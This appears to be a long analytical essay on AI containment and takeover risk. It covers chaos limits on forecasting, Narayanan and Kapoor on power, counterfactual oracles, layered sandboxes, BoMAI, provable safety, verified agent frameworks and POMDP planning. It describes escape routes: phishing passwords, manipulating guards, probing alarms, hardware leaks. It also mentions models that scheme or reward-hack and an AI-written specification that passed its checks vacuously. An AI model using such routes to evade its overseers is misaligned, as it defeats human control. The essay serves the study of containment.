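Barak and Edelman consider whether companies would do better with cleverer bosses. They find this implausible, because companies already pay their bosses so much that they could presumably hire cleverer ones if that helped. This is a fair point about the existing candidates, but an AI could be cleverer than any of them.

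One reader also questioned the essay's sorting of the occupations. Scientists can pursue a plan for many years, as when Richard Hamilton's outline of a proof of the Poincaré conjecture eventually led to Grigori Perelman's proof. Many executives, by contrast, think mostly about the next quarter, and many politicians about the next election. The scores also all come from people, so we can learn little from them about a machine well outside the human range.

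### How chaos limits forecasts

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give a physical reason why forecasts decay. They start with Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the entire future. Heninger and Johnson reply that nobody can measure anything perfectly, and that in a chaotic system a tiny error soon becomes a large one. If the error at the start is δ₀, then after time t it has grown to

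δ(t) = δ₀ · e^(λt)

where λ measures how fast errors grow in that system. If a forecast stops being useful once its error reaches Δ, its horizon is

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀)

The forecast horizon therefore increases only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. Suppose the error in a storm's predicted position doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when it is 1,000 kilometres out. A forecaster who knows the storm's position to within a kilometre has about ten days. Each thousandfold improvement in precision adds about ten more, so knowing the position to within a metre gives about twenty days, and to within a millimetre about thirty. Heninger and Johnson say that real weather simulations are useless after about ten days, after which historical averages for the place give better predictions.

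Heninger's example is pinball. A ball bounces between round discs with a radius of 2 centimetres, set 5 centimetres apart. If the ball hits a disc slightly off target, it leaves at a slightly wrong angle, and by the time it reaches the next disc the error is at least five times as large (twice the gap divided by the radius). An initial error the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, grows to more than 2 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is enough to make the ball miss a disc. Quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, so even an unlimited intelligence could not predict where the ball would go after that.

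Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes people partly unpredictable. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows whether the brain as a whole mostly does. If it does, they argue, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people, because it could not always predict how someone would respond to what it said, and so could not control them precisely for long.

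### Planning without long forecasts

Heninger and Johnson concede that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they can't predict what it will do next. For example, we know roughly how many wet days to expect in Oslo next year, but not which days will be wet. They add that this fails in some systems, where the statistics shift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

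An attacker who can keep trying can succeed by knowing only how often an attack works. Suppose an AI system sends emails to trick people into revealing their passwords, and each has a 1% chance of working. The system cannot tell who will be fooled, but if the attempts are independent, 500 emails give it a better than 99% chance of getting at least one password. It would have much worse odds against a single gatekeeper who switched it off after the first suspicious message. People's unpredictability is therefore a better defence when the system gets few attempts.

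A planner can also influence what it can't predict. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that expert pinball players keep the ball where they can control it and avoid the chaotic parts of the table. They might catch it on a flipper and aim for a ramp that brings it back. Among the discs, too, the limit of 12 bounces applies only to a ball that nobody touches. If a machine could nudge the ball after every bounce to within a millimetre of its intended path, the error would grow to about 5 millimetres by the next bounce, and the machine would correct it again. This could go on indefinitely without atomic precision.

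Another commenter replied that this works only with "ongoing intervention", because errors grow as before once a system loses contact with whatever it is steering. The same commenter suggested that an AI's influence over someone might wear off if that person just spent some time in nature, away from it. People the AI is trying to steer can also make corrections, and can choose some actions at random so that it cannot anticipate them. How quickly and continuously a contained system can communicate with the outside may therefore matter as much as how well it forecasts. A system that can exchange messages with its gatekeeper all day can adjust to each reply, but one that can send only one report a week has to guess much further ahead.

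Other participants doubted that people's unpredictability protects them much, because con artists manipulate people without predicting their every thought. The AI that out-persuaded expert debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had no model of anyone's neurons either. Heninger and Johnson may still be right about precise, long-term control, but getting someone to open a door requires only brief control.

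A sensible planner also prefers plans that work however the unpredictable parts turn out. The furniture maker's agent cannot know whether a storm will flatten the forest, but it can sign contracts with mills in two regions. People also deal with bad weather mostly by building roofs. The chaos argument applies to plans that depend on long chains of exact predictions, which the best plans in business and war often don't need.

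Another reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such strategy fails. This is a good objection to the claim that takeover is impossible, but they claim only that an AI would probably not have an insurmountable advantage. Even if a winning strategy exists, the AI has to recognise it among many that look equally good, and long horizons make that harder.

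But escaping containment may not take a long-term strategy. Stealing a password and copying files to another computer could take minutes, and the result can be checked immediately. This is a short-term task by Barak and Edelman's own definition, and they expect AI to surpass current human performance at hacking. They hope that people with AI tools will prevent such attacks by proving far more software secure. Their argument about horizons therefore applies mostly to what a system could do after it escaped.

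### Intelligence and power

An AI system that escapes still needs money, machines and people willing to help it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor think that arguments about superintelligence overlook this step. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they say that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate.

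Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to increase indefinitely. For people to lose control, a capable system would also have to acquire a great deal of power and then act against human interests. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can stop a capable system from acquiring power, so they try to make sure it uses that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of relying on alignment and would rather limit how much power a system has.

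They would do this largely with methods engineers already use. The furniture maker could give its agent a spending limit and no access to the payroll, following the security principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs. A circuit breaker could halt the agent if it sent an unusual number of offers. The company could also audit the agent before using it, monitor it afterwards, and make its actions reversible where possible. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action. They expect that reviewers would end up approving actions without checking them, or that companies requiring approval would lose out to less careful competitors.

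Much of this is a form of containment, and it gets harder as systems become more useful. An agent that can sign contracts without asking permission will close deals faster, so the company has a reason to give it the power that the limits were meant to withhold. Narayanan and Kapoor think that market forces will mostly discourage this, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber, whose safety records were worse. But they acknowledge that companies in many industries have neglected safety when other people suffered the harm, and that regulators had to step in. They also leave a large exception, military AI, out of their analysis.

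Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, by contrast, predicts in *Import AI 435* (2025) that AI systems will "ultimately absorb power from humans" rather than give them more of it. In *Import AI 458* (2026), he writes that if AI advances as much as he expects, people cannot treat it as a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that games give people the wrong idea of what intelligence can do. They argue that machines are far better than people at chess largely because people calculate slowly, and that speed matters much less in most other work. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think people are already close to the limit of what is possible at both.

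Forecasting competitions now provide evidence on the first prediction. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues does not settle the second, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that people often give to charity voluntarily in tests of this kind. Nobody in those experiments had to do anything dangerous or ruinous. But the AI's lead over the coached debaters depended on its speed and the length of its messages. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, because persuasion seems to be one of the fields where human slowness does matter.

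Their position has since become more conditional. In the 2025 essay, they thought AI was more likely to take on a gradually larger role in AI research than to reach a sudden moment of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. In a conference talk the following July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct unless something like recursive self-improvement brings a discontinuity. This condition matters because many people who fear superintelligence expect that discontinuity. Narayanan has not given up the central distinction, and an October interview on The Ezra Klein Show was titled "Intelligence Isn't Power".

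Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace of the transformation. They want many different defences, of which alignment is only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. They also use the paper to launch a research organisation that will study, among other things, the prospects of recursive self-improvement.

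### What has changed since 2022

Several premises of Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay are out of date. They wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but developers now use it to train general-purpose models, for example by rewarding them for passing coding tests. Barak, who teaches at Harvard and now also works on OpenAI's alignment team, traces some of the scheming, hacking and lying of current models to such rewards in the discussion below *A non review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). This behaviour does not require a long-term goal, but it shows that training on short-term objectives does not guarantee good conduct. Barak and Edelman also doubted that intelligence helps much with manipulating people, since nobody can talk a dog out of a bone. The recent persuasion experiments make that comparison look weak.

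In 2022 it was an open question whether AI could carry out strategies lasting years. Barak now writes, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), that an OpenAI model can clearly "conceive and execute long-term plans". This model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and a summary of its reasoning fills 125 pages. But by the essay's own definition, a mathematical proof is a short-term goal. People can check it on its own merits, and nobody changes the problem while the model works on it. The result removes doubts about how many steps of reasoning an AI can string together, though it is much weaker evidence about plans that depend on rivals, customers and luck.

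Barak's reasons for optimism have also changed. In 2022 they rested on the unpredictability of the world, but now they rely heavily on other AIs to protect people. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on how powerful it is compared with everyone else. North Korea might have ruled the world if it had appeared 200 years ago with its present weapons, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak concedes that a superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed if it were the only one, but argues that people could survive it if other superintelligences, with more computing power between them, were defending them.

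The 2026 essay goes further and describes a contest in which one side is much more intelligent. That side could predict its opponent's strategy, but not its random choices, and might have moves the opponent doesn't know about. This is close to what Yudkowsky calls cognitive uncontainability. Barak's remedy is to make sure defenders have more computing power than attackers and use it wisely.

Barak disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how a takeover would happen. He expects the ability to plan to grow continuously, and misaligned systems to cause visible and increasingly serious failures long before any of them could take over. An AI that lacks power can use its intelligence to get some, for example by hacking into an electricity grid, but Barak expects it to face many obstacles. He accepts that AI systems built deeply into the world's infrastructure could cause human extinction if they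 all turned malicious at once. Critics in the same discussion reply that failures by weaker systems are a poor test, because an AI that cannot yet win has good reason to behave well until it can.

This disagreement depends on whether AI systems have persistent goals of their own. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak calls the lack of significant scheming or collusion perhaps the best news in AI safety, because it lets developers use models to monitor other models. Barak would not ask a student to supervise a twin brother's exam, but developers regularly have one copy of a model check another, and this works because each copy does the task it was given. In online comments, Barak describes two developments that could stop this from working. Models might begin to behave in ways that only persistent goals could explain, and keep the same goals whether acting or monitoring.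 Or developers might replace their many separate copies, each with limited information, with a single system that talks to everyone and knows the full context.

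## The view that containment can be engineered

People who design containment try to work out which effects a particular design blocks and what has to be true for it to work. They rarely claim that a box could hold any mind forever. Some designs rely on the system having a particular goal and ensure that it gains nothing by influencing the outside world. Others use hardware or software barriers to restrict the system without assuming anything about its goals.

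### Oracles

An oracle, a system that only answers questions, is the most obvious design because it cannot itself move money or run machines. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

An oracle can cause trouble even if it doesn't try to escape. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes this risk for an oracle programmed to give whichever answer is most likely to come true. If it predicts that a shaky bank will fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and make the bank fail. But people who ask about dangers usually want a warning that turns out to be wrong because they acted on it.

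A "counterfactual oracle" avoids this problem. In the original design, a separate part of the system occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it. The developers use these erasures to make the oracle always give the answer that would best predict the future if nobody read it. If a regulator asked about the bank, the oracle would predict whether the bank will fail if nobody gets a warning, which is what the regulator needs to know. In a later version, the erasures happen only in the imaginary world the oracle uses for planning, so users never lose a real answer.

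This removes one motive for manipulating people, as long as the developers can give the oracle exactly this goal. An oracle that picked up a different goal in training could still use its answers to pursue that goal. The method also works only for predictions. It does not help with a bridge design, which is useless unless somebody reads it.

### Containers for testing

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) wanted a container in which researchers could safely test an unfamiliar artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental tasks, and trust the results. Their example is a very capable system trained only to get a high score at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs in the game that allow scores impossible in normal play. The system would look for such bugs too, and might then find others in the computer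 that runs the game. It could get out of the container this way even if escape was never its goal. Researchers would have to run tests to find out whether testing the system was safe.

The container must therefore meet six requirements. It has to block every channel the developers did not intend, keep the system from altering the logs that people read, and shut the system down if automatic checks find something wrong. It must also let researchers repeat a run exactly, return the hardware to a clean state, and run several tests at once with no communication between them. Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all six requirements, but thought engineers could build it mostly from existing tools.

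For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues looked up the major sandboxing products in a public database of security flaws and found that every one they checked had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. Since no single tool seemed reliable enough, they recommended stacking barriers of different kinds, with alarms in the outer layers. An AI system that broke through one barrier would then probably set off an alarm before it got through the next. The system should not be able to inspect the alarms, because it might learn to avoid them.

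If three barriers each have a one in ten chance of failing, and they fail independently, all three will fail only once in a thousand times. This estimate is probably too optimistic for a very capable system, because whatever gets it through the first barrier may also help with the second. But several barriers with alarms give people a chance to switch the system off after only some have failed, which a single barrier does not.

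The guidelines also cover what the system knows. Books on psychology or negotiation would help it manipulate its guards, and manuals for its own hardware would help it find flaws. Developers control what a contained system reads, so they can keep secrets from it more easily than companies can keep secrets from hackers. But a system needs a great deal of information about people to learn what they value, so developers who want to align it inside a box have to give it some of the knowledge that makes it harder to contain.

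### An agent with nothing to gain outside

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a physical box with a limited goal. Their agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives the agent a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. The operator can press a button to leave at any time, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps. The agent acts only to maximize its reward in the current episode.

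Suppose the agent thinks of a way to make a fortune and bribe somebody to give it perfect scores. It would need the operator to carry the plan out of the room, but by the time the door opened, the agent would already have received its last reward for the episode, so the plan would earn it nothing. An agent without this limit could gain from taking over the world, because it could then set its own rewards for as long as it ran. In Barak and Edelman's terms, BoMAI has only short-term goals, because it seeks only the rewards it can get before the door opens.

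This argument has a gap, because the rewards are still stored as numbers in a computer's memory after the door opens. The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), calls silicon "a famously mutable substrate". The agent has to learn from experience how its rewards work. Its reward might be the number that the operator enters, or it might be the number that the computer stores, which somebody could change later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both explanations fit the agent's experience equally well. An agent that believed the second might try to trick the operator into having somebody tamper with the memory.

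To prevent this, the designers make the agent prefer explanations that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. To predict later tampering, a model must keep track of the outside world while the door is shut. A model in which only the operator's entry counts can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends. In the 2019 version, a model's starting weight is proportional to

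β^ℓ

where ℓ is the number of memory cells it needs during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with 1/1,024 of its weight, other things being equal.

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards in it do not depend on any outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. They prove that

lim (β→0) P(from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a benign model) = 1

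By choosing a small enough β, the designers can therefore make it as close to certain as they like that the agent will eventually have no incentive to influence the outside world. The paper also proves that the agent will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often as it learns.

The proof assumes that the room leaks nothing, that nobody tampers with the computer, and that an accurate description of the real environment is among the models the agent considers. It also assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. To support this last assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at the better programs on a public leaderboard for simple game-like tasks and found that those for larger environments used more memory. This is encouraging, but it falls far short of showing that a sufficiently accurate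 model that isn't benign always needs more memory than the true one.

The theorem also puts no limit on how long "eventually" is, so the agent might make ambitious plans in its early episodes. Nobody could build the agent, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. Its designers hope practical systems can use its features. Developers could easily copy the door and the limited goal, but they would have to show separately that a trained system's goal really was limited to the current episode.

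The design does not protect the operator either. The agent has an incentive to do anything that gets the operator to enter a higher number, including flattering or threatening them.

### Proofs that people can check

BoMAI and the counterfactual oracle both depend on the system having the right goal. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue instead for building AI systems that provably meet requirements written by humans. They consider this the only way to guarantee controlled AGI.

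The proposal works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof checker can be a program of a few hundred lines, short enough for people to inspect. They could ask an untrusted AI to write a program and a proof that the program meets their requirements. If the checker accepted the proof, it would not matter who wrote it, because even a superintelligence cannot validly prove something false. Neural networks are usually too complicated for such proofs, so Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI tools will extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code that people could verify.

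The theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues does not rule this out. The harder problem is deciding what to prove. "This program never opens the floodgate" is a precise requirement, but making "this program never harms anyone" precise would require a mathematical description of harm, people and the physical world. A proof about a chess program can refer to the complete rules of chess, but no such rules exist for the effects of medical advice. Proofs are therefore most useful where engineers can list the possible effects, as they can at a software interface.

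### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney's containment verification works at that edge. A language model by itself only produces text. An ordinary program, called an agentic framework, reads the text, identifies the requested action, and carries it out. This program is far simpler than the model, so engineers can prove things about it.

In the proof, the AI is a procedure with nothing inside, which may return any action that the framework recognises. It could be helpful, faulty, or brilliant and hostile, and the proof has to hold in every case. The engineers write a policy that says which steps are acceptable. Whether a step is acceptable can depend on the state of the software before and after it, the action that the AI requested, and the effect on the outside world. They then describe the framework twice, first as a simple abstract model and then in detail. The theorem says that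 the detailed version obeys the policy at every step, whatever the AI does, if two conditions hold:

1. The abstract model obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
2. Every step of the detailed version matches a step of the abstract model with the same action, and if the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the detailed one.

The two versions start in matching states. Whatever action the AI chooses, the second condition provides a matching abstract step, which leaves the two versions in matching states again. The first condition guarantees that the abstract step obeys the policy, so the detailed step must obey it too. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

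Moon and Varshney did this proof for PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They then used Dafny to translate the verified program into Python so that people could run it.

Suppose the furniture maker wants an agent to review its timber contracts without sending them to anyone. The framework recognises three actions: reading a file, using a tool and finishing. The policy lets the agent read files only in the contracts folder, use only a calculator and take at most 100 steps. This is close to the policy that Moon and Varshney proved for a file-reading agent. If the agent tries to email a contract to a rival, the framework blocks it because email is not an allowed tool. The framework also blocks the agent from reading the payroll, which is in another folder.

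The proof also covers requests that nobody has thought of, and it doesn't depend on how clever the AI is or what its goals are. At the start, the agent has done nothing, so it has broken no rules. Suppose it has still broken none when it makes its next request. If it asks to read a file, the framework reads the file if it is in the contracts folder and otherwise refuses. If it asks for a tool, the framework either starts the calculator or refuses. If it asks to finish, or reaches 100 steps, the framework stops. None of these outcomes breaks a rule, so by induction the agent never breaks one.

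### What effect exclusivity leaves out

The proof shows that the agent cannot send the contracts anywhere through the framework. To conclude that it cannot send them at all, we have to assume effect exclusivity. A flaw in Python, the operating system or the hardware could break that assumption, and the proof doesn't cover any of these. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a serious flaw in Linux that went unnoticed for nearly a decade until April 2026. They recommend running the verified framework inside an ordinary sandbox, so that each protects against some failures of the other.

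The example also has a more mundane gap, because many companies use models that run on the AI developer's servers. The framework has to send such a model the text of each contract before the model can choose the next action, so a contract leaves the company's computers every time the agent reads one. The proof is still valid, because the agent never took an action that sends data. The furniture maker would have to run the model on its own computers or trust the developer with its contracts.

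The policy can also be wrong. If somebody has saved a copy of the payroll in the contracts folder, a policy that lets the agent read that folder also lets it read the payroll. Moon and Varshney found a subtler mistake when they had AI models write the formal specifications. One of their test agents retrieved documents, but the policy template had places only for files and tools, not documents. In one version, the AI left the list of tools empty and proved that every tool on it was permitted, which was true only because the list was empty. The specification passed all three automatic quality checks, and the policy on documents went unenforced.

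That version came from an AI that could see the framework's code while writing the safety property. When the researchers hid the code, the AI used the list of tools to record documents, and the proof was no longer empty. The researchers still want an additional check for empty proofs.

### The cost of proof

Engineers have long been able to prove things about software, but they rarely did because it took so much expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. So far, containment verification seems to take much less work. The AI models that wrote specifications for Moon and Varshney also wrote the proofs, and repaired any that Dafny rejected. Moon and Varshney ran this process four times, on two example agents, and each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Dafny accepted every final proof, and took at most 2.5 seconds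 to check each path through the program.

Two agents are a small sample, but the results suggest that cost may not remain the main obstacle. They also give some support to Barak and Edelman's hope that AI would help people prove far more software secure. However, the proofs cover narrow claims. For example, the formal model leaves out timing and what happens when a program does several things at once.

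Proofs that rule out memory errors could also close many of the security holes that worried Babcock and colleagues, who noted that machine-learning software is often written in languages where such errors are common. But PocketFlow, at about 100 lines, is much simpler than commercial frameworks, and Moon and Varshney regard larger frameworks, with dozens of actions, as the real engineering test.

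### Harm through permitted answers

A container that works perfectly still lets answers out, and people may act on them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones.

One remedy is to limit how much the system can communicate. Babcock and colleagues cite Yampolskiy's proposal to allow a small number of yes-or-no answers, which the container shuffles before release. Ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible combinations, so the people asking could decide in advance what they would do in each case, and drop any question where the wrong answer could lead to disaster. They could not do this for a 300-word message. Yes-or-no answers can't describe a new drug, but they could help a laboratory choose which of its own candidates to test first.

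Cohen and colleagues prefer to let the operators learn from faulty solutions. After finding a fault, the team understands the problem better and can ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal. They do not think deception by their agent would be dangerous, because it has no goals outside the room, so developers could keep adjusting the procedure until it worked. This is reasonable for answers that fail quickly and do little harm, but less reassuring for a drug whose side effects take ten years to appear, or if the agent turns out to have goals outside the room.

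A more drastic proposal would stop the systems from talking to people at all. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) would put several very different superintelligences in separate boxes, where they could not talk directly to each other either. Each could modify itself with the others' approval and submit a proof that it was aligned. The others would judge the proof, gaining reputation when they agreed with the largest consistent group and losing it when they did not. A system could leave its box once it had a good reputation and several other reputable systems had accepted its proof.

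Negozio compares this to a professor whose students say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. Honest students will agree, while liars probably won't. But two liars might both say the front left tyre because it comes to mind first, and superintelligences trained on the same human writing might share many such habits. The protocol would also end by releasing a superintelligence because other superintelligences had vouched for it. Negozio assumes that somebody has already built a box, so the protocol would not solve that problem.

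### Physical leaks

The room that Cohen and colleagues designed for their agent is meant to block all known ways for information to travel through space. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry about the unknown ways. Negozio leaves the problem of leaks through radio, sound and heat to others. Shielding against radio signals exists, though according to Babcock and colleagues the military is its main user. They also warn that developers may connect an isolated machine to something else to get around a technical problem.

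Extra software barriers do not stop information leaking through the hardware. If a box has five separate exits, each with a 1% chance of being left unsecured, the chance that at least one is unsecured is about 5%. Adding layers to four of them does not reduce the risk from the fifth. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose a similar rule for judging tests: a claim about how a system will behave in use is only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs. A machine-checked proof about a framework therefore cannot support a claim of complete isolation if nobody has measured what the hardware emits.

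Engineers can reply that a signal does no harm unless someone or something receives it. One form of heavy containment in the 2017 guidelines puts the data centre somewhere very inaccessible, which leaves fewer receivers nearby. Guards can also search for unauthorised equipment and limit who comes in. These measures make an unlisted channel harder to use, though they do not prove that the list of channels is complete.

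### Usefulness and competition

The furniture maker's agent would be more useful if it could look up timber prices online, and even more useful if it could run any program. But each addition weakens the guarantee. If the list of permitted actions includes running any command, as it does for many programming agents, a proof that the AI takes only permitted actions rules out very little. Moon and Varshney accept that the strength of their guarantee depends on how narrow the list is.

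Babcock and colleagues distinguish three levels of containment by what they cost developers. The examples come from both of their papers.

| Level | Cost to developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Similar to using a software library | Sandboxes, firewalls, an off switch within reach |
| Medium | Noticeably slower or less convenient work | Specialised hardware, independent live supervision, keeping the AI from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs |
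| Heavy | Severe loss of speed or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers, a data centre in a very remote place |

They expected developers in a race to reject heavy containment, because anyone who used it would fall behind. Responsible developers might accept medium containment if costs stayed within the same order of magnitude. Light containment would probably not hold a superintelligence, but it could stop weaker systems, and it would protect researchers who had built something more capable than they realised.

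They therefore want to counter commercial pressure by making good containment inexpensive. They want its designers to work with AI researchers and test it with the tools those researchers already use, because otherwise researchers will disable an important protection the first time it gets in their way. Less expensive proofs should also help, since a company has less reason to go without a verified framework if it adds little cost.

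Engineers can also recover some usefulness by dividing up the work. One agent could read the contracts without internet access, while another looked up timber prices without seeing the contracts. An ordinary program could pass the prices to the first agent and send nothing back. This works well when people know in advance what information each part of the job needs, but badly for open-ended jobs such as negotiating with the sawmill, where the agent may need to do something nobody anticipated.

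Moon and Varshney add that customers and regulators can at least read a list of permitted actions and object if it is too long, which they cannot do with what a model has learned in training. But a company may choose the longer list if its customers prefer a more capable agent. Heavy containment is more realistic for testing a new model before release, when only a few researchers need its answers and the company has not yet promised it to anyone.

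## Whether hidden information weakens a superior planner

A chess program is given the position of every piece. An AI system in a box may have to guess which requests set off an alarm, and a system that has escaped may have to guess who is looking for it. If a planner loses much of its advantage when it has to guess, hidden information should help the people trying to contain it. Mathematicians have studied planning with hidden information since the 1960s, and AI programs have now played several games of this kind against the best human players.

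### Acting on a belief

The standard model of planning with hidden information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) defines a POMDP by its possible states, actions and observations, and its horizon, or number of steps. It also specifies the probability of each starting state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation in each state, and the rewards. The agent knows all of this but never sees the current state. It needs a policy, a rule for what to do after every possible sequence of actions and observations.

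The agent doesn't have to remember the whole sequence. It can keep a belief state instead, which gives the probability of each hidden state in light of everything the agent has seen. When it takes an action a and then receives an observation o, it updates its belief b with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum is the probability that the action led to state s′, before the agent takes the observation into account. The agent multiplies this by the probability of getting that observation in s′, then divides by the overall probability of the observation so that the new beliefs add up to 1.

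*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) uses a small example throughout, in which an agent stands in front of two doors. Behind one is a treasure worth 10 points, and behind the other is a tiger that loses the agent 100 points. The agent can open a door, or it can give up 1 point to listen for the tiger, which indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again.

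At the start, each door is equally likely to hide the tiger, so opening one is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 points on average. Suppose the agent listens and hears a growl on the left. It now believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points, so it is still better to pay another point and listen again. If the second growl also comes from the left, the probability rises to

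0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97

and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7 points. If the second growl comes from the right, the two cancel out and the agent is back where it started.

The best policy is always to listen until the belief passes some threshold and then open a door. *Convex Is Back* (2025) derives the threshold for an agent with one move left by comparing the immediate rewards. If b is the probability that a door hides the treasure, opening it beats listening when

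10b − 100(1 − b) > −1

which means that b must be above 0.9. An agent with more time may want to be surer than that. If the game ended as soon as the agent opened a door, a third listen would also be worth paying for, but a fourth would not. After three matching growls, opening the door is worth about 9.4 points. The treasure is worth only 10, so no further information could repay its cost of 1 point.

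Some AI systems that seem capable do this badly. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents played the tiger game 40 times. They opened a door on the first turn every time, relying on a single 85% reading. They were right 32 times, which under the game's scoring is an average loss of 12 points per door. Agents that kept a description of their beliefs in words behaved the same way. They collected more evidence only when they had an explicit probability.

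Even a perfect planner can fail if its observations are poor enough. Suppose the agent hears the growl from the tiger's actual door only 60% of the time. To pass the threshold of 0.9, it must hear six more growls from one door than from the other, which takes about 25 listens on average. The penalties for that many listens would add up to more than the treasure is worth, so no policy makes a profit.

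The guards of a contained system can try to put it in this position. They can use silent alarms, so the system never learns which of its requests they noticed, and switch it off when they catch it probing. Babcock and colleagues advise keeping the system from inspecting its alarms, which has the same effect. But this works only while the guards control what the system observes. After an escape, the system could look for better sources of information.

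### How hard the planning problem is

Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, compare planning with and without hidden states. If the agent can see the state, a computer can find the best policy in about K⁴ operations, where K is the largest of the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. If the state is hidden, the obvious methods take exponentially long. One plans for every possible history of actions and observations, and runs into what researchers call the curse of history. With 10 actions and 10 observations, there are 100 combinations at each step and 10⁴⁰ histories after 20 steps. The other plans for every possible belief about the state, and runs into the curse of dimensionality. With 30 unknown yes-or-no facts, there are more than a billion possible states, so a single belief is a list of more than a billion probabilities.

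In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy over a limited horizon is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. Later researchers showed that getting within a fixed distance of the best score is just as hard. For processes that never end, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that whether some policy reaches a given score is undecidable, meaning that, as with the halting problem, no program can always determine the answer.

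The second result matters less in practice than the difficulty of the limited problem. In the version that Golowich and colleagues describe, rewards count for less the later they arrive. If each reward counts 5% less than the one before, all the rewards after step 200 add up to less than a thousandth of one immediate reward. An agent can ignore them and still do almost as well as possible.

But that difficulty is a worst case. Golowich and colleagues looked at how the 1987 proofs work and noticed that, in the simpler one, the agent gets no observations about the hidden state at all. It is like playing the tiger game without being able to hear. They therefore asked what happens if every observation is at least somewhat informative. Take any two beliefs, b and b′, and work out how often each observation should occur under each of them. The condition is that these frequencies must differ by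 at least some fraction γ of the difference between the beliefs:

‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

Here O is the table of observation probabilities, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. In the tiger game γ is 0.7, and it would fall to 0.2 if the agent heard correctly only 60% of the time.

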